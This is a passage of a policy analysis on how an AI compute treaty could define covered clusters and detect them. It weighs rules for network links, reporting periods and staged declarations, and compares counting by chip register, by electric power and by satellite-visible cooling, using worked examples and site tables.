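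A new link between two data halls can create a larger cluster without any new chips. The closest nuclear precedent is at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, where Iran changed the connections between two groups of installed centrifuges. In 2023 the IAEA objected that Iran had made a "substantial change" to the plant's declared design without telling it in advance, according to Crisis Group, an organization that studies conflicts. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the IAEA's account incorrect, and the IAEA increased its inspections.

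An AI treaty could avoid such an argument by explicitly requiring a state to give notice before adding any link that changes which machines count together. If the link requires a trench for fiber, digging takes long enough for a quarterly notice to suffice. If it needs only a software command, the state would have to give notice when the operator installs the equipment.

Splitting a cluster is harder to judge, because an operator may have an honest reason, such as selling a hall. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans evasive splitting and, similarly, rotating small groups of chips among sites, but enforcing these bans may require evidence of the operator's intent. A simpler rule would count the parts as one cluster until inspectors confirmed that the fast link between them was gone.

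Under existing rules, a state must still declare a site for some time after it falls below the threshold. A Schedule 2 plant site remains declarable if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, while for Schedule 3 only the previous year counts. The period in the Commerce proposal is seven quarters, or a year and nine months. The longest period applies to former chemical weapons factories that a state has converted to peaceful use, where inspectors keep unimpeded access for ten years.

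An emptied AI site is worth monitoring because its power supply and cooling are still there. Judging by Abilene's first building, a company with enough chips could refill it in about three months. If the operator's duty to report ended the day the chips left, the treaty body would have almost no time to notice a refill. Requiring short quarterly notices for about two years seems a reasonable compromise, and the requirement could end earlier if the operator removes the power equipment. The chips need a separate rule, such as the certified destruction that Scher and colleagues require, because they could be used to form a cluster somewhere else.

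### One site over three years

Suppose a treaty covers clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured at 16 bits. It uses the quarterly notices and seven-quarter follow-up from the Commerce proposal. It also requires a state to declare the whole campus and report every change to it. A company builds two halls, A and B, on one campus.

| Date | Change | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Advance notice | Declaration |
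|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, year 1 | Hall A opens with 60,000 H100s | 60,000 | None | None |
| October 1, year 1 | 28,000 Rubins replace the H100s | 112,000 | April 15, year 1 | First declaration of the campus |
| March 1, year 2 | Hall B opens with 15,000 Rubins and no fast link to A | 112,000 | October 15, year 1 | Hall B added to the map and chip list |
| September 1, year 2 | A fast link joins A and B | 172,000 | April 15, year 2 | One cluster instead of two |
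| February 1, year 3 | The company removes the link | 112,000 | October 15, year 2 | Two clusters, once inspectors confirm |
| August 1, year 3 | 8,000 Rubins leave Hall A | 80,000 | April 15, year 3 | Final chip count and the chips' destination |

The change in October of year 1 brings the site into the treaty, but it would be the easiest to overlook because Hall A's power use only fell from about 72 megawatts to 70. A treaty body that relied on new buildings to identify changes would not examine the site until the following March, when Hall B opened.

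The link in September adds 60,000 H100-equivalents to the cluster in one day, although the campus has no more chips than it had in August.

After August of year 3, neither hall is above the threshold, since A has 80,000 H100-equivalents and B has 60,000. But the campus still has 140,000, and restoring one link would put it above the threshold again. Under the seven-quarter rule, the company would keep filing short notices until April 15 of year 5. If the treaty used Schedule 2's three-year period instead, the state would have to declare the site until the end of year 6.

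A cluster near the threshold might cross it several times a year as chips break and replacements arrive. The follow-up period prevents the site from dropping in and out of the register each time. Drafters could also exempt small changes from reporting, such as those below 5% of a covered cluster's capacity, as long as they counted the changes cumulatively. Otherwise, a company could expand a cluster by 4% every month and make it 60% larger after a year without reporting anything.

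### Starting with the largest sites

Hundreds of clusters may already be running when a treaty takes effect, and nobody can give advance notice of those. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged schedule that would give data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents 10 days and those above 10,000 another 30 days, with smaller ones to follow.

This order matches what inspectors can check. The notes to the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website estimate that governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks. They would need sales records, interviews with technicians and sometimes the police to find small ones. The notes compare this to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

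Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the treaty body reliably tracks all new chips, it has to search for hidden ones only at the start. Any cluster a state hides in those first weeks may therefore stay hidden. A staged schedule has a serious drawback, then, because it gives states more time to hide chips.

The delay also leaves room for a large training run. A site with 90,000 H100s would be below the first line and would have 40 days before its own deadline. At 40% of peak, it could perform

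90,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.46 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

or more than 100 times the draft's limit on training runs. The limit could apply from the first day, but nobody would yet be checking that site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required declarations all at once but phased in inspections. A state had 30 days to declare all its Schedule 2 plant sites, and the OPCW then aimed to make its first visits within three years. An AI treaty could also require states to declare every covered cluster within 30 days, then have inspectors visit the clusters in order of size over a much shorter period. A state could still leave out a small cluster, but it would have to file a false declaration in the first month, before it knew how well the inspectors could search. Thirty days seems ample for a threshold of 10,000 chips but may be too short for a threshold of 16, because officials would first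 have to find the clusters in their own country.

Half-built sites need their own rule. For Schedule 1, the Convention gives existing facilities 30 days to declare and requires 180 days' notice for new ones, so a facility due to open two months after the treaty took effect would fit neither category. Such cases would be common with AI. Abilene had at least one building in operation and others unfinished in every month from October 2025 to October 2026. The simplest solution is to treat everything under construction when the treaty takes effect as existing, and to include it in the first declaration at its planned capacity. The order of inspections should also use planned capacity, or a company could delay a chip delivery to move its site down the list.

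## Counting chips or electric power instead of clusters

The definitions so far attach a treaty's duties to a cluster or a site. A treaty could instead attach them to each AI chip, wherever it is, or to any building that uses more than a set amount of electricity. Either approach would spare drafters only some of the arguments about network links and site boundaries.

### The case for counting chips

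Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should track chips more than data centers, partly because a rule about data centers also covers buildings without AI chips. An example is the duty, mentioned earlier, to report every site above 5 megawatts. That much power could run about 4,200 H100s or the ordinary servers of a bank or ministry. Inspectors would look for AI chips inside and ask what they were used for, so it might be easier to monitor the chips from the start.

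A rule about data centers can also miss the chips that matter, as in the earlier example of one training run spread over 20 small sites.

The chips come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body that monitored these companies would know about a chip before anyone had decided where to install it.

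A chip count doesn't depend on where a facility's boundary runs, either. The four-building site from the first section has 24,000 H100-equivalents on a chip register, regardless of who owns the buildings or how fiber connects them.

### Why a chip register still needs places

Unlike buildings, chips can be moved, so a register entry that is accurate on the day of delivery has to be checked afterward. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, but they need a list of data centers first. Alternatively, each chip can be roughly located by having it reply to messages from servers at known locations, since a quick reply can't come from far away. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and colleagues expect a version that could withstand a capable state to take two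 to five years to develop. Until then, they think the only feasible option besides destroying the chips is to keep them in monitored buildings.

A register also counts 5,000 chips the same way whether they share a fast network or sit in 5,000 separate offices. The treaty would still need a test for clusters to decide which entries in the register inspectors should check.

A list of locations is not enough, however. Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster from the data center that hosts it, and point out that a state could have an undeclared cluster inside a known data center.

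Nobody has a complete register yet. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the leading AI chips to an owner, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten it had located the facilities for only 15% of them. (The 46% given earlier for its site database is a share of computing capacity, not of the number of chips.) Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could find the owners of many of the other 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

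How much such a gap matters depends on the rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on using new training algorithms. By monitoring chips, inspectors can't rule out that someone is using the banned algorithms in a secret data center, but they can prevent their use on the monitored chips, which would probably include those at all the largest sites. A rule about running finished models is harder to check because running them takes few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

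Scher and Thiergart think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction, a milder conclusion than their argument suggests. They also think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues also combines the two by tracking chips from the factory into declared facilities. States would have to keep their chips in few enough locations for inspectors to monitor.

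### Electric power in two American orders

Electricity is an attractive test because utilities already measure it and a large site can't run without it. American policy has used it, though to help builders rather than inspect them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It offers faster permits and financial support to a "Data Center Project", defined as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.

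A project also has to qualify, for example by having a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million or by adding more than 100 megawatts of load. These alternatives hardly matter for data centers, since any that meet the definition already add more than 100 megawatts. They matter more for related projects that the order also supports, such as power plants and chip factories.

The order revoked the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which President Biden had signed six months earlier and which would have leased federal land for AI sites. The definitions in Biden's order contain no figure for power. An "AI data center" is one used primarily to develop or operate AI. A "frontier AI data center" must also be capable of developing, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches the state of the art in performance or in the computation used. A "dedicated space" within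 a building can be a data center, so one rented hall could count separately.

The two approaches can give different results for the same site. Suppose a state-of-the-art training run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, chips achieve 40% of their peak performance, and four months is a reasonable time for the run. Including cooling, an H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts and a Rubin about 2.5.

| Site | Power | Time for the run | Frontier AI data center (Biden) | Data Center Project (Trump) |
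|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hall with 38,000 Rubins | 95 MW | 95 days | Yes | No |
| New hall with 84,000 H100s | 101 MW | 174 days | No | Yes |
| Existing buildings refitted with 129,000 H100s | 155 MW | 113 days | Yes | Only if the refit adds over 100 MW |

The case in the last row resembles that of the five working data centers that Meta emptied and joined into one cluster. The word "new" makes sense in an order about construction, but in a treaty it would exempt many refitted sites.

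Biden's definition is closer to what a treaty is meant to cover, but it is hard to apply. The state of the art keeps changing, companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and two governments could disagree about what is reasonable. Trump's is easier to apply, but a power meter can't show whether a load is "dedicated to AI", so someone still has to look at the equipment. The order also leaves "facility" undefined. A company with two neighboring 60-megawatt halls would presumably call them one facility to get the order's benefits, but would have reason to call them two under a treaty with inspections.

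### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

A treaty that limited power would have to specify whether the limit applied to the computing hardware or the whole building, and to capacity or average consumption. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Abilene site has a total capacity of 147 megawatts, of which about 103 go to the computing hardware and most of the rest to cooling. With the chips used there, a 100-megawatt limit on capacity would allow about 124,000 H100-equivalents if it applied to the hardware, but only about 86,000 if it applied to the whole building. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a limit based on electricity bills would be looser than either.

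The type of chip makes a larger difference. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which generally count only the power for computing hardware and rate chips by their performance at 8-bit precision. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhu, China | Huawei, four types | 53,000 | 197 | 270 |
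| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs | 199,000 | 237 | 840 |
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | Google TPUs | 904,000 | 395 | 2,290 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports more than four times as much computing as one at Wuhu. A rule based on power would therefore be stricter for countries with less efficient chips, which currently include China.

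The ratio also changes at a single site. Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity to more than quadruple. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues, a fixed power limit allows

1.6^3 ≈ 4.1 times as much computing after three years, and
1.6^5 ≈ 10.5 times as much after five.

A 100-megawatt limit that allowed 83,000 H100s at first would allow the equivalent of about 340,000 three years later. A threshold in operations per second would continue to represent the same amount of computing, though it may still need to change as algorithms improve.

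Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computing capacity rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, or 75 each on average, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Many of these mines would meet a 50-megawatt threshold even with no AI chips.

### What outsiders can see at each size

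Power is more useful for finding sites than for defining them, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The building must remove that heat, usually with equipment that a satellite can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs become harder to detect as a site gets smaller, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What else looks similar |
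|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Computing hardware equivalent to 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. Larger sites are even easier to detect because permits, news reports and new power lines also reveal them.

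Electricity records also become less useful for finding clusters as the clusters get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also have steady loads. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts looks like any of millions of ordinary business customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group within a few years, but probably not every site in the second.

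There is little evidence for a line at 10 megawatts. It comes from the reasoning about cooling and from the computer program mentioned earlier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program missed four sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Its sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so its real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the study shows what is possible at 10 megawatts and doesn't rule out finding smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may well do better than a public program. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

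Some data centers above the line are exceptions too. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Satellites detect heat, and newer chips give off less of it for the same amount of computing. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents in Rubins, measured at 16 bits, needs only 2,500 chips and about 6 megawatts, which is in the range Clymer's sample didn't test. "About 10,000 H100-equivalents" is therefore a fair summary of the size satellites can detect for sites using H100s, but somewhat optimistic for the chips companies are buying now.

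Finding a site is also easier than measuring it. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the electric power supplied to a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140. That range corresponds to 89,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips, or 19,000 to 38,000 with Wuhu's. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

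### Using power and deliveries as alarms

Power and chip deliveries are poor tests of whether a treaty should cover a site, but they are useful for deciding which sites to ask about. A treaty could require the operator of any site that passed a set level of power or deliveries to send the government a short form with the number and type of its AI chips. Only a cluster above the threshold for computing capacity would become a covered facility.

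The power alarm has to go off before a site full of the most efficient chips reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. A Rubin provides four of them for 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.625 kilowatts each. With a safety margin of 20%, the alarm would be at

100,000 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 50,000 kilowatts, or 50 megawatts.

If a later chip needed half as much power for the same work, the formula would give 25 megawatts, so the drafters could write the formula into the treaty and recalculate the number as chips change. Deliveries could trigger the alarm when one site or one buyer receives 50,000 H100-equivalents within a year.

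| Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Alarm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 300 MW | 0 | Power | No |
| Cloud data center, mostly ordinary servers | 80 MW | 5,000 | Power | No |
| Existing hall refitted with 28,000 Rubins | 70 MW | 112,000 | Both | Yes |
| Distributor's warehouse with 30,000 boxed Rubins | Almost none | 120,000 | Deliveries | Not until someone connects them |
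| Four halls in different towns with 7,500 Rubins each, joined by fast links | 19 MW each | 120,000 | Deliveries to the buyer | Yes |

The four linked halls show why deliveries should be counted by buyer as well as by address. Each hall is well below both alarm thresholds, and only the shared buyer suggests that they might belong together. Inspectors would then examine the links between them.

Most alarms would be false, which is acceptable as long as answering one takes little effort. The smelter's owner would write "none" on a form, and other states could compare the answer with satellite images or ask for a visit. Scher and colleagues would even consider sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters, in case somebody had turned one into a data center. A government should find it easier to accept a brief visit to confirm that its classified network's racks hold no AI chips than to accept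 regular inspections.

This arrangement works less well as the threshold falls. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the formula puts the power alarm at 5 megawatts, which is the rule that Scher and Thiergart criticize. At 16, it puts the alarm at 8 kilowatts, about as much as seven American homes use, so the alarm is useless. In their ratings of methods for international inspectors, Scher and colleagues consider power monitoring very useful for clusters of 10,000 or more and of no value at 1,000 or below. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful even at 16.

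A delivery alarm depends on records, though, and those are weakest for chips bought before the treaty. Manufacturers and distributors could supply sales data for the past few years, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 50,000 of these were running in one place, they would use about 60 megawatts and set off the power alarm, but 5,000 would set off neither alarm.
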